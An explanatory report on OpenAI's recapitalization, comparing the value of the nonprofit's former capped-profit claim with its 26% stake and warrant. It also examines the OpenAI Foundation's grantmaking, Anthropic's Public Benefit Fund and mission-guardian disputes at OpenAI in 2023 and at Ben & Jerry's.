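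Few investors ever make 100 times their money, so the cap would rarely matter in an ordinary business. But OpenAI expected that, if it succeeded, it would create "orders of magnitude more value" than it would owe its investors and staff.

The 100-fold cap applied only to the first round. OpenAI negotiated later caps with each investor and expected them to be lower as the risk fell. Fortune (2019) reported that Microsoft invested in 2019 but was not part of the first round. An online post, *Info on OpenAI’s “profit cap”*, quotes Altman as describing the cap as "single digits now" by 2021. Documents that Fortune (2023) obtained fit that description. They capped Microsoft's return at $92 billion on a planned total investment of $13 billion, about seven times its money. Venture capital firms buying employees' shares at the time could make up to $150 billion.

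The documents also set the order of payment. Some early partners would get their investment back first, and then 75% of profits would go to Microsoft until it recovered its investment. After that, Microsoft would take 49%, other investors 49% and the nonprofit 2%, according to a Semafor report cited by Fortune (2023). The nonprofit would have received very little until investors reached their caps, and nearly everything after that.

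OpenAI may have loosened the caps well before it abolished them. The Decoder's *Microsoft to invest ten billion US dollars in OpenAI* (2023) relayed a report that investors' maximum payouts could grow by 20% a year. The online post on the profit cap gives the starting date as 2025 and notes that OpenAI had not acknowledged the change. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten. If OpenAI's value grew more slowly than the caps, the nonprofit might never receive the leftover profits.

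### The shares and the warrant

In the recapitalization, investors, employees and the nonprofit all exchanged their old claims for ordinary shares with no cap. The Foundation got its 26% stake, then worth about $130 billion, and kept control.

The Foundation also received the warrant. OpenAI describes it as a right to buy shares at a set price, which can benefit the Foundation if the share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. The further the share price is above the set price when the warrant expires, the more shares the Foundation gets. OpenAI has not published the set price or the number of shares, so outsiders cannot calculate what the warrant would pay.

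A tenfold rise in the share price over 15 years requires growth of about 16.6% a year. If OpenAI never issued another share, the company would then be worth $5 trillion, ten times its value at closing. But OpenAI issues new shares to raise money, so its total value would have to be higher than that for the share price to rise tenfold. The Foundation would apparently get nothing if the share price rose twentyfold by the eighth year but was only eight times its starting level in the fifteenth.

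Suppose the set price is exactly ten times the closing price and the warrant pays out in shares in the usual way. For every share the warrant covers, the Foundation would receive stock worth the market price minus the set price. That would be a fifth of a share if the share price had risen to 12.5 times the closing price, and half a share if it had risen to 20 times.

At the end of 2025, the Foundation's holdings included $140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to shares, presumably the warrant, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). A right to buy a share is worth less than the share itself, so the warrant must cover more shares than $26.8 billion would buy. If both figures are based on the same share price, that is more than about 5% of the company (26.8 ÷ 140.2 × 26%). The true figure is probably a good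 deal higher, because the warrant pays nothing unless the share price rises tenfold.

### What each claim would pay

A simple model shows what the nonprofit traded. Let V be the company's value and C the total that all the capped investors and employees may take. Under the old structure, the nonprofit's claim is worth V − C if V is greater than C, and otherwise nothing. Its new stake is worth 0.26V, leaving out the warrant. The two are equal when:

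V − C = 0.26V, so 0.74V = C, and V = C ÷ 0.74

OpenAI never published the total cap on investors' returns. If it was $1 trillion, the nonprofit's shares and its old claim to everything above the cap would be worth the same when the company is worth about $1.35 trillion. The nonprofit is better off with its shares only if the company is worth less than that.

| Company's value | Old claim | 26% stake |
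|---|---|---|
| $500 billion (at closing) | Nothing | $130 billion |
| $1.25 trillion | $250 billion | $325 billion |
| $1.35 trillion | about $350 billion | about $350 billion |
| $3 trillion | $2 trillion | $780 billion |
| $10 trillion | $9 trillion | $2.6 trillion |

OpenAI reached the second of these values in November 2026, according to *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026). On these assumptions, the exchange still looked slightly favorable to the nonprofit a year later.

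The result is very sensitive to C. The two maximum returns in the 2023 documents add up to $242 billion. That sum leaves out the first-round investors and everyone who invested later. It also leaves out the reported 20% annual increases, which alone would take it past $1 trillion in about eight years. If C had been only $242 billion, the old claim would have been worth $258 billion at closing, about twice what the Foundation received.

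Microsoft's stake suggests the caps had already begun to matter. After the exchange it was worth about $135 billion, according to The Daily Upside's *Microsoft and OpenAI Finally Finalize Their Terms of Divorce*, well above the $92 billion maximum in the 2023 documents and above the $110 billion that one 20% increase would have allowed. The deal reduced Microsoft's stake from 32.5% to 27% but removed the limit on what Microsoft could earn.

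The table also understates what the old claim was worth at closing. A right that would pay nothing at today's price can still be valuable, because the company may grow. Suppose OpenAI could only have stayed at $500 billion or reached $10 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim would have had a higher expected value than the foundation's stake if the chance of reaching $10 trillion was more than about 2%. OpenAI's stated purpose assumes that AI could transform the economy, so its directors could hardly have dismissed a chance of that size.

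### Timing, risk and whether the caps would have lasted

The model leaves out timing, and the nonprofit might have waited a long time for its money. If C was $1 trillion and OpenAI paid out $100 billion of profit every year, investors and employees would have taken nearly all of it for ten years. The Foundation can sell shares now. OpenAI's Joshua Achiam argued after the deal that "great things can start happening much sooner", according to a *Writeup of OpenAI Forum event with Jason Kwon and Joshua Achiam*. Not For Private Gain also counts earlier spending as a benefit of the exchange. A charity that wants to prepare society for powerful AI may achieve more with a billion dollars before that AI arrives than with many billions afterward.

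The shares are also safer, because they have value in any future where OpenAI does, whereas the old claim paid well only if the company became one of the most valuable in history. Most charities would sensibly prefer the shares, but the OpenAI nonprofit's mission is about the same unlikely futures in which its old claim would have been valuable.

New investors would have reduced the nonprofit's claim under either structure. If the company reached $10 trillion, the Foundation's stake would be worth $2.2 trillion at 22%, the low estimate for 2026, instead of $2.6 trillion. Under the old structure, a new investment of $10 billion with a sevenfold cap would have put another $70 billion ahead of the nonprofit.

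The model also somewhat undervalues the nonprofit's old claim by treating it as worth nothing below the caps. In 2019, the nonprofit received its own capped stake in return for the assets it transferred to the new business. Not For Private Gain cites a 2023 report that put the nonprofit's equity at about 2%, which would have been worth roughly $10 billion at closing.

It's also doubtful that the caps would have lasted long enough for the nonprofit to receive any money from them. OpenAI warned in 2019 that it might change the structure "as the world changes", and it reportedly raised the caps four years later. A cautious buyer would therefore have paid less for the nonprofit's claim. But the nonprofit's board controlled the company and had a duty to protect the charity's assets, so it could not fairly use the risk that it would give the claim away as a reason to value it less.

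### The argument over the price

Not For Private Gain accepts that the final terms were much better than OpenAI's first offer. In January 2025, the nonprofit's proposed stake was reportedly worth about $30 billion, which the group puts at 9% to 19% of the company, depending on the valuation used. By September, Taylor (2025), in *Statement on OpenAI’s Nonprofit and PBC*, promised more than $100 billion. The final 26% stake was worth $130 billion. Some of that increase came from OpenAI's rising value, but the nonprofit's percentage also grew.

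The group's main objection is that the public lost its right to the "above-cap" profits, which OpenAI had once presented as a central part of its charitable purpose. Those profits would be largest if AI made one company enormously rich, perhaps by doing work that people are now paid to do. Many people might then need a share of the money, but the exchange assigned about three-quarters of it to private shareholders. Not For Private Gain said it would be pleased if the shares and warrant together matched the expected value of the old rights, calculated from the financial projections OpenAI had shown investors, but it thought this unlikely.

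The warrant could narrow the gap but would almost certainly not close it. If OpenAI were worth $10 trillion, the Foundation would need to own 90% of it to match the old claim, and the other shareholders are very unlikely to have agreed to a warrant that large.

Not For Private Gain also raises the concern that the warrant rewards speed and might make the Foundation's safety committee less willing to halt a release. This is a fair concern. The warrant adds a deadline, although the old claim gave the nonprofit an even stronger financial interest in enormous growth, since it would have kept every dollar above the caps.

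Outsiders cannot properly check these estimates because OpenAI has not published an independent valuation of what the nonprofit gave up. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labor leaders and foundations asked California to have the charity's assets properly valued. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) rejected this on the grounds that the request assumed a change of control that was not going to happen. That answer is weak because the nonprofit kept control but still gave up a financial claim, which has value whoever controls the company. OpenAI had recognized this in 2019, when the nonprofit's board obtained an independent valuation before transferring assets to the for-profit business.

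OpenAI says the Foundation's directors took advice from independent financial advisers and unanimously approved the terms of the 2025 exchange. Almost all of those directors also sat on the board of the company on the other side of the deal. The nonprofit's accounts don't establish the value of what it gave up either. The OpenAI Foundation reported net assets of about $14 million at the end of 2024, so its books recorded little or no value for a claim that it exchanged ten months later for $130 billion of stock.

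Delaware's review is the best evidence that somebody independent examined the price. Attorney General Jennings presumably would have objected if Moelis, the investment bank her office hired, had told her that the charity was badly underpaid. But the state does not appear to have published the bank's analysis, and the promises it obtained concern control, safety and reporting rather than money. The price also had to meet only a low standard to avoid a lawsuit, since a price can be defensible in court without being the best the charity could have got. In July 2026 Aguilar and Bracy were still writing about a "valuation problem".

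### Musk's offer

In February 2025 a group led by Elon Musk offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets, more than three times the value of the stake then under discussion. Musk's lawyer, Toberoff (2025), wrote in the letter of intent that the buyers expected to acquire "all assets" of OpenAI, Inc., the nonprofit. They had made only a "limited review" of its finances, so the letter was an opening bid.

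OpenAI called Musk's bid a sham by a competitor who wanted to disrupt its fundraising. This claim has some support, since Musk's lawyers said he would drop the bid if OpenAI gave up its plan to become a for-profit. But even if the bid was insincere, charity directors who accepted $30 billion after turning down $97.4 billion would have had difficulty justifying their decision to an attorney general.

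The final terms compare better with Musk's offer, because the Foundation kept the control that Musk would have bought and its stake was worth about a third more than his bid. But the company had also become more valuable since then. Musk's price was 62% of OpenAI's October 2024 valuation of $157 billion, but only 29% of the $340 billion at which it was reportedly raising money when he made the offer. Compared with the 29% figure, the Foundation did well to get 26%, a warrant and continued control. Its 26% is less than half of the 62% figure, though Musk's price included control.

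### Whether OpenAI had to change

OpenAI's strongest defense is that the nonprofit's old claim would have been worth much less if the company had kept its old structure. OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to invest because it could not offer "traditional and easy-to-understand equity interests". Those who did invest made their money conditional on a change. One such investment, from the Japanese firm SoftBank, was worth $30 billion, according to The Daily Upside. When the deal closed, Fortune (2025) wrote that people saw ordinary equity as critical to raising the billions OpenAI still needed.

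If that is right, it's misleading to compare the two claims at the same company value. Suppose ordinary shares let OpenAI grow to $10 trillion, making the Foundation's stake worth $2.6 trillion. With C at $1 trillion, the old claim would have paid that much if the company had reached $3.6 trillion. So even in this extreme case, the exchange was worthwhile if the caps would have kept OpenAI below $3.6 trillion. Fortune (2025) quoted Taylor making a simpler version of the argument, that the nonprofit's stake is worth more the more OpenAI succeeds.

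Investors were reluctant, but that doesn't show that 26% was the right size for the Foundation's stake. OpenAI itself had accepted money on the condition that it would restructure, which weakened the nonprofit's position before the final terms were settled. Investors also had a great deal to gain from removing the caps, and would probably have made concessions to get that. They were willing to invest on the new terms, but we can't tell from that whether they would also have accepted a Foundation stake of 35%, or a higher cap instead of none.

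### The health insurers

The petitioners compared OpenAI with the California health organizations that became for-profit companies in the 1990s. The best known was the insurer Blue Cross of California, which in 1993 moved most of its business into a for-profit subsidiary, WellPoint, and sold about a fifth of the shares to investors. At first it gave nothing to a new charity, arguing that the nonprofit itself had not converted. After pressure from state officials and consumer groups, the full conversion in 1996 provided more than $3 billion for two new foundations, the California HealthCare Foundation and the California Endowment.

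OpenAI replied that the comparison "misses the mark" because its nonprofit was not converting and because the cases the petitioners cited relied on laws about health facilities. OpenAI may well be right about the law, but the financial principle is harder to dismiss, since in the Blue Cross case the charities received the value of the business the nonprofit had built.

That principle would have entitled OpenAI's nonprofit to less than the whole company, because outside investors had put in billions of dollars and had first claim on the profits up to their caps. The nonprofit had a right to the remaining profits and control of the company, and it kept the control. A payment on the Blue Cross model would have matched the value of those remaining profits, which OpenAI has never published. For advice on its charitable work, OpenAI did turn to people who knew the precedent well. It appointed Robert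 Ross, a former head of the California Endowment, to a commission that one of the endowment's former executives convened.

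## How much money has reached the public

The OpenAI Foundation gave about $41 million to more than 200 organizations in 2025, EconoTimes reported. That was about 0.025% of the value of its OpenAI shares, which were worth about $167 billion at the end of the year. The shares can't fund public work until the Foundation sells them or gives them away.

That ratio is weak evidence of how much the Foundation will give in future, because it received the shares on October 28 and started the year with net assets of only about $14 million. Its 2025 grants came to about three times that amount.

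Nearly all of that money went to 208 American nonprofits in a single $40.5 million round, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI's Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025). The recipients' work included technology training for young people, mental health support for veterans and AI literacy. The grants came from the People-First AI Fund, which OpenAI set up before the recapitalization, so they had little to do with the new shares.

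### Grants in 2026

The Foundation's first full year, 2026, is a better test. In March it planned to spend $1 billion during the year, according to TBPN Digest's *OpenAI's new nonprofit foundation to spend $1B in 2026* (2026). By early December it had approved $1 billion of grant commitments in eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to a short Chinese news item, TMTPost's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构*. It had therefore met its March target only if commitments count as spending. If "several hundred million" means $300 million to $500 million, the Foundation paid out roughly seven to twelve times as much as in 2025.

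| | Amount | Share of $167 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Grants in 2025 | $41 million | 0.025% |
| Commitments approved in eight months of 2026 | $1 billion | 0.6% |
| A 5% payout for one year | $8.4 billion | 5% |
| The Foundation's main pledge | $25 billion | 15% |

The Foundation made the $25 billion pledge when the recapitalization closed. Taylor named two fields for the money, health and "AI resilience". The health work starts with open health datasets and funding for scientists. AI resilience means technical work to protect people and institutions from AI's risks, much as the cybersecurity industry protects them from hackers. Taylor gave no deadline. If every dollar approved in 2026 counted toward the pledge, the Foundation would have committed 4% of it in a little over a year. At $1 billion a year, it would need 25 years to commit the full amount.

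Some of the money probably doesn't count, because the OpenAI Foundation now has a third program, for civil society and philanthropy, which was not one of Taylor's two fields. That program's grants are the easiest to trace. In October 2026 the Foundation awarded $50 million to 163 nonprofits in 35 states and Washington, D.C., an average of about $307,000 each, according to its *Supporting Communities* (2026). One recipient, Greater Bakersfield Legal Assistance, which gives free legal help to poor residents of Kern County, California, is testing AI tools for taking on new clients and for translation. Another, the Nashville Jazz Workshop, wants to make its concert archive searchable.

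These grants are useful and unrestricted, so recipients can spend the money on rent or salaries, but they make up only a twentieth of the $1 billion. The Foundation's home page also lists projects on public health data and on AI forecasting for smallholder farmers, but it doesn't give their costs.

### The 5% rule

American law requires most private foundations to pay out roughly 5% of their investment assets each year, counting both grants and the reasonable costs of making them. A foundation has until the end of the following year to pay what it owes for a given year, and then faces a 30% tax on any shortfall. At the stake's earlier value of $167 billion, 5% is about $8.4 billion a year. At the $1.25 trillion valuation OpenAI reached in November 2026, a 22% stake is worth about $275 billion, and 5% of that is nearly $14 billion.

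The OpenAI Foundation doesn't have to pay any of this, because it is a public charity. The nonprofit law scholar Aprill explains why it still qualifies as one in *Is OpenAI Foundation a Private Foundation?*, although its change of name in 2025 led some commentators to think it had become a private foundation. None of the main promises to California and Delaware sets a minimum for grants either. If the Foundation gave away almost nothing for years, an attorney general would have to argue that its directors were neglecting the charity's purpose.

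Public charities are exempt partly because a charity with many donors has to keep persuading them that it uses their money well. The OpenAI Foundation, with hundreds of billions of dollars in stock, doesn't need donations, so this reasoning fits it badly.

Even a private foundation would not have owed $8.4 billion for 2025. The rule counts an asset in proportion to the part of the year the foundation held it, and the OpenAI Foundation held its new shares and warrant for 65 days:

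5% × $167 billion × 65 ÷ 365 = about $1.5 billion

That money would have been due by the end of 2026. Even after the $41 million and the several hundred million dollars paid by early December, the Foundation would have needed to pay about $1 billion more in under four weeks. Its giving has been slow even by a standard that allows for its late start, though the gap is much smaller than one would infer from the 0.025% figure.

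Reclassifying the Foundation as a private foundation would be a bad way to speed up its giving. A private foundation and its insiders together generally cannot own more than 20% of a company's voting stock, and the tax rules normally measure votes by the power to elect directors. The Foundation's Class N stock lets it appoint the whole board of OpenAI Group, so it would be far over the limit and might have to give up control. Anyone who wants both the 5% payout required of private foundations and a charity in control should ask Congress for a new rule.

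The Foundation could also lose its public charity status without anyone intending it. The usual tests for that status are based on where a charity's support came from over five years. Dividends count against the charity, while profits from selling shares are excluded. If OpenAI started paying the Foundation billions of dollars in dividends, the Foundation might no longer pass.

### Selling shares that don't trade

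OpenAI is not listed, so the Foundation cannot sell shares on an exchange to fund grants. It would have to find private buyers, agree on a price and probably get the company's permission, since private companies usually restrict who may buy their stock. Dividends are unlikely soon because OpenAI spends so heavily on computing power, and the warrant pays nothing for 15 years. OpenAI now aims to list in 2027, but large shareholders normally promise not to sell for about six months after a listing.

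These obstacles explain some of the delay but probably not most of it. The funding round OpenAI announced in March 2026 raised $122 billion, almost 15 times what a 5% payout would have required. The Foundation could have asked to sell some of its shares to the same investors. OpenAI might not have welcomed that, because money spent on the Foundation's shares would not go to the company. Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board, so they would have been on both sides of that disagreement. The Foundation could also borrow against its shares or give some directly to other charities.

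A shortage of staff may have mattered just as much. The Foundation was still looking for an executive director in March, according to TBPN Digest, and in August it published an appeal for people to "come build" it. A payout of $8.4 billion would be close to what the Gates Foundation spends in a year with roughly 2,000 employees. A new charity that tried to give away that much in its first year would probably waste a lot of it.

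Waiting has also made the Foundation richer. Shares it could have sold for $8.4 billion at the end of 2025 were worth about $16 billion by November. But nearly all its wealth is in one company, and the share price could fall. In December EconoTimes reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue had not grown in two months and that its quarterly performance was nearly 20% below internal projections. A charity in that position would usually sell some shares just to spread its risk.

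### Anthropic's fund

Anthropic keeps its public-benefit shares inside the company. In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announced the Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which would start with 5% of the company's shares. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026), which compares the announcement with Anthropic's stock market filing, reports that the Fund received 846,840,960 shares. They were worth about $70 billion at the $83 offer price and $75 billion on November 20, when the stock closed at $88.91, according to Zinner.

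The 5% is based on the shares that existed, or that employees and others had a right to receive, on June 30. Anthropic then sold about 1.4 billion new shares in the public offering and a private sale alongside it, which reduced the Fund's stake to about 4.6%.

The board can add as much as 2% each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%. The announcement described this as a 50% increase "above a set baseline", which can mean two things. If each step is half of the baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2 and 2.5 times the baseline, and so on. If each step is 50% above the one before, they come at 1.5, 2.25 and 3.375 times the baseline, and so on.

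| Share price | Multiple of the $83 baseline | Fund's maximum if steps are counted on the baseline | Fund's maximum if steps compound |
|---|---|---|---|
| $124.50 | 1.5 | 7% | 7% |
| $166 | 2 | 9% | 7% |
| $249 | 3 | 13% | 9% |
| $332 | 4 | 17% | 11% |

In the passage of the filing that Token Runner quotes, each step is "50% above the prior share price milestone", and the first is measured from the offer price. The steps compound, so the Fund would reach 17% only at a share price of about $945. Even the 11% figure is slightly too high, because the share sale had already cut the Fund's stake to about 4.6% and each new batch of shares dilutes the earlier ones. If the Fund kept every share and nothing else changed, it would own about 10.1% of the company after three steps.

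The stock must close above the milestone on at least 90 of the last 120 trading days, and its ten-day average must also be above the milestone just before the new shares are issued. The board may then add the shares "in its discretion", so it can add fewer or none. The OpenAI Foundation has a firmer position because its warrant gives it a right to more shares if the price rises far enough.

### A company subsidiary

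The Fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic chose this form over a charity so that it could switch between kinds of giving, including large donations to nonprofits and "direct distributions to specific populations". A charity can help people who are poor or in distress, but it would have trouble justifying payments to every worker whose job AI had changed, including the well-paid ones. An LLC could make those payments, invest in a business that retrains people, or support a group abroad without the checks that a charity has to carry out.

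The drawback of this flexibility is that nothing described in the public documents commits the money to charitable use. A charity's property can never go back to its founders, but Anthropic owns the Fund and everything in it. According to the filing, the shares may be "transferred or donated to a third party, or otherwise sold", and that wording doesn't require the proceeds of a sale to go to a good cause. No attorney general supervises the Fund as a charity. The Fund has no duty to pay out 5% a year or to file the kind of tax return that revealed the OpenAI Foundation's $41 million.

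The company is in effect holding its own stock, so its accounts don't count the shares as outstanding while the Fund has them. Creating the Fund has therefore cost the other shareholders very little so far. They will bear the cost when the Fund gives away the shares or the proceeds from selling them, so until then the $75 billion is better described as a plan to give.

The Fund doesn't give anyone more control of Anthropic, because it holds non-voting Class N stock. Delaware law also generally stops a company from voting its own shares through a subsidiary. But a charity that received a billion dollars' worth of the Fund's shares could probably vote them, because Class N shares generally convert to Class A when they pass to an outsider.

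The public can't confirm whether shareholders approved the Fund. On October 18 Anthropic described the 5% commitment as "subject to stockholder approval". The October 26 filing reported that the company had contributed the shares, but Token Runner found no mention of a vote in it. Anthropic was still a private company at the time, and Delaware lets shareholders give approval by written consent, without a meeting. They most likely did so between those dates.

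### The founders' promise and the staff match

Anthropic's larger claim is that roughly 20% of its shares will go to the public good. At the offer price, that would be about $280 billion, as much as the OpenAI Foundation's whole stake was worth in November. The Fund accounts for a quarter of that. The other 15% of shares would come from the founders' promises and from a program in which employees pledge shares and the company matches them. Anthropic has not published the split between these two sources.

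Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, according to ABC News' *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new 'public benefit' fund* (2026). The announcement describes the pledge more narrowly, as 80% of their shares in Anthropic. In either version the promise is personal, so the company doesn't owe the money. A general promise to give to charity, with no named recipient or date, is also very hard to enforce. A founder who died 40 years from now could keep the promise by leaving the shares to a family foundation.

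The founders may well keep their promise sooner than that. They made it when the company was new and the shares were worth little, and going back on it now would embarrass them. They could also give away most of their fortunes without losing any power over Anthropic, because their voting majority comes from the Class F share.

Only Anthropic's matching program has a track record. About half of the company's employees take part, and it cost the company $541 million in 2025, around 4% of operating expenses. That is about 13 times what the OpenAI Foundation gave away that year, but the two figures are not directly comparable, because an accounting expense can include promised shares that no charity has yet sold or spent.

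### Who picks the recipients

The OpenAI Foundation's board decides how to spend its money. Nonprofits could apply to the People-First AI Fund, and the Foundation says community feedback helped shape its three priorities for 2026: support services, the arts and local journalism. Anthropic's board decides what the Public Benefit Fund gives until the board approves a separate governance structure. Anthropic promised to share details of that structure "in the coming months". Its founders and employees choose causes for their own shares.

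If the coming rules for the Fund gave an independent board the power to choose recipients, set a minimum yearly payout and prevented Anthropic from taking the shares back, the Fund would have most of a charity's safeguards and could still pay people directly. If the company's own directors kept control of the giving, they could speed it up or slow it down to suit the company's needs.

Nonprofit advocates fear that the OpenAI Foundation could set a precedent for a new kind of corporate philanthropy, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*. OpenAI responds that a charity with shares and control can give more as the company succeeds. This is true, but a charity that depends on one company's success also has a reason to avoid grants that would hurt the company.

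### Giving in the company's own field

Much of the money goes to work involving AI, which both companies sell. All 163 nonprofits in the OpenAI Foundation's 2026 round are exploring how AI could help them. If a legal aid office learns to use AI and serves more tenants, its clients benefit, and so does the company that sells it the software. The Foundation lets grantees choose any product or none, which is an important safeguard. But OpenAI makes the best-known chatbot, so some of the new users will probably become its customers.

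Open health datasets are easier to justify, because a university or a competitor can use them as readily as OpenAI can. Spending on AI resilience is harder to judge. Better defenses against AI-assisted hacking protect hospitals and power grids no matter who built the AI, and few other donors could pay for them on this scale. But those defenses are needed partly because of products like OpenAI's. When the Foundation pays for them, it may spare the company a cost that lawmakers would otherwise impose, and the grants strengthen the company's argument against stricter rules.

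As a 501(c)(3) charity, the OpenAI Foundation may benefit a private company only incidentally, so it could not run a program whose main effect was to sell ChatGPT subscriptions. The rule still allows many grants that help both the public and OpenAI, and it doesn't apply to Anthropic's LLC.

Anthropic helpfully keeps work with both public and commercial value, such as safety research and discounts for nonprofits, inside the company and presents the Fund as a way to do other things. Its main example is help for workers whose lives AI disrupts, and it had already committed $200 million to research and support in this area. Such help could do a lot of good without selling any software, and it could also improve the company's reputation. Rao (2026), in *Anthropic pledges at least 5% of shares to public-benefit fund*, noted that the announcement came as Anthropic prepared to list its shares amid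 increasingly negative public reactions to AI.

A grant made from mixed motives can still help the person who receives it. Grants that could cost the companies money would be better evidence of a foundation's independence. The OpenAI Foundation could, for instance, fund research into whether chatbots harm teenagers and guarantee that the researchers can publish whatever they find.

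## What happened when mission guardians used their power

A charity can give money away without upsetting a company's investors, but firing the chief executive or stopping a sale would upset them. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are mission guardians, bodies that can override a company's investors to protect its stated purpose. Fried and Reiter know of only one other company whose guardians had a mission so likely to conflict with profit, the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's. Guardians openly defied investors at Ben & Jerry's in 2021 and at OpenAI in 2023, and lost both times.

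### OpenAI's board removes Sam Altman

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board had complete legal control of OpenAI's business. Its directors chose their own successors and apparently owed investors nothing. OpenAI had told investors it would be wise to view their investment "in the spirit of a donation".

At noon on November 17, four of OpenAI's six directors told Altman on a video call that he was no longer chief executive or a director. The four were Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo; and two researchers from outside the company, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. The remaining director, Greg Brockman, was not on the call and resigned in protest. The board said publicly that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with it. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that former directors testified at the 2026 trial of Musk's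 lawsuit that Altman had misled them.

The people who then fought the decision had no vote on it. Microsoft owned 49% of the for-profit company but learned of the firing only minutes beforehand. Microsoft, Thrive Capital and other investors pressed for Altman's return. The board refused and appointed a new interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman, Brockman and their colleagues.

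Microsoft's offer gave OpenAI's employees another place to work. On November 20, about 700 of the 770 signed a letter saying they would move there unless the board resigned and Altman came back. The signers included Sutskever, who had helped remove Altman, and Mira Murati, whom the board had made interim chief executive three days earlier. Many employees also had money at stake, because Thrive had been about to lead a purchase of their shares that valued OpenAI at $86 billion.

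Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told the directors that it could not be their duty to let the company die. One director replied that destroying it "could be consistent with the board's mission". That may have been legally correct, but destroying OpenAI would not have stopped the research. The same people would have gone on building the same technology at Microsoft, an ordinary company whose directors had no duty to humanity.

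On November 22 the board gave in and reinstated Altman as chief executive. D'Angelo was the only director to keep a seat, and Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to board meetings. Altman rejoined the board the following March. Sutskever and Murati eventually left and founded competing companies.

People still disagree about why the board acted. News reports described a conflict over safety, including a dispute between Altman and Toner about a research paper in which she criticized OpenAI's approach and praised Anthropic's. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the new board, concluded in March 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because part-time directors get most of their information about safety from the chief executive.

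The recapitalization did not fix the weakness that led to the board's defeat. The Foundation can replace every director of OpenAI Group, but it still can't make engineers stay. Employees now hold ordinary shares with no cap on their value, so they could lose even more money in a similar crisis.

### Ben & Jerry's against Unilever

When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it agreed to share power with an independent board. Nine of the eleven directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. The board was primarily responsible for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. It could block any use of the trademark that it reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity. Unilever kept control of finances and operations and appointed the chief executive, so the staff worked for Unilever, not the board.

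The two sides kept their disputes private for about twenty years, and the board seems to have won some of them. The board says that it objected in 2008 to closing a factory in Waterbury, Vermont, and that Unilever kept the factory open.

In May 2021 the board apparently decided that selling Ben & Jerry's ice cream in the West Bank was inconsistent with the brand's integrity. In July, over Unilever's objections, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would end sales in the territories Israel controls beyond its 1967 borders and would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract when it expired at the end of 2022. The chief executive, a Unilever appointee, added a sentence promising that the brand would stay in Israel under a different arrangement. The board publicly disowned the statement. Israeli law bars sellers from refusing customers because of where they are, so leaving the territories probably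 meant leaving Israel altogether.

Opponents of the boycott could hurt Unilever much more than they could hurt Ben & Jerry's board. At least six American states ordered their pension funds to sell Unilever securities, the licensee sued, and Israel's competition authority opened an investigation. Nelson Peltz, an investor known for demanding changes at underperforming companies, told Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board.

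The licensee had been about to lose his contract. In June 2022 Unilever settled with him by transferring ownership of the rights he needed to sell the ice cream permanently in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names.

The board sued Unilever and settled that December. Unilever agreed to provide $5 million for human rights and humanitarian groups and to buy almonds from Palestinian growers. The two sides then fought over how to carry out the settlement, and the board sued again in 2024.

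Unilever spun off its ice cream brands in December 2025 as The Magnum Ice Cream Company. Magnum changed the Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, counting the years they had already served, which disqualified the chair and two others. The remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign Magnum's code of conduct. That left only the parent company's two appointees on a board that was supposed to be outside its control. In early 2026, the former directors asked a court to let them challenge the changes.

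### Why guardians might defeat their own mission

Fried and Reiter draw a general lesson from these cases. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. A company that installs guardians assumes that directors chosen by investors will not protect society and that guardians will.
2. Profit can be measured, but benefit to society can't, so a company cannot design pay that rewards guardians for pursuing the mission well.
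3. Guardians choose their own successors, so nobody can replace them for pursuing it badly. The paper calls them "agents without principals".
4. They may therefore do too little, giving way to investors, founders and employees who own shares. This is the usual criticism.
5. They may also do too much, and both harm investors and bring about the opposite of what they wanted. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble".
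6. If a large majority of shareholders can remove the guardians, the guardians will try not to provoke them. They can still influence the company, but only up to a point.

The paper calls the removal power in the last step a "kill switch". Its main example is Anthropic's failsafe, as it stood before the company listed its shares. Fried and Reiter expect investors to use such a switch when guardians behave unreasonably, but not when humanity is really in danger, partly because investors would fear public criticism and government intervention.

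The authors claim only that a kill switch makes guardians more likely to do too little, and they say that guardians might work well at some companies, even indefinitely. They doubt that OpenAI's present directors will repeat 2023. They worry about successors decades from now, since nobody in 2000 expected the quiet directors of Ben & Jerry's to be followed by a board that would fight Unilever over the Israeli-Palestinian conflict.

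The paper discloses that Fried served as an expert witness in a confidential arbitration related to one of the disputes it discusses.

### How well the argument fits its own cases

The argument relies on two failures and on Anthropic, whose guardians haven't been tested. Ben & Jerry's counts as a failure even though its arrangement lasted 21 years before the conflict became public. If its guardians saved a factory during that time, that should be counted as well.

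Some of the harm to investors is also hard to attribute to the guardians. Unilever lost almost $10 billion of market value around the time of the boycott announcement, but it released disappointing results in the same week, and rising commodity prices were hurting its profit margins. Its chief executive announced his retirement in September 2022, after both the ice cream dispute and a failed attempt to buy a large business from the drugmaker GSK. The state divestments and the lawsuits are better evidence, because they were direct responses to the boycott.

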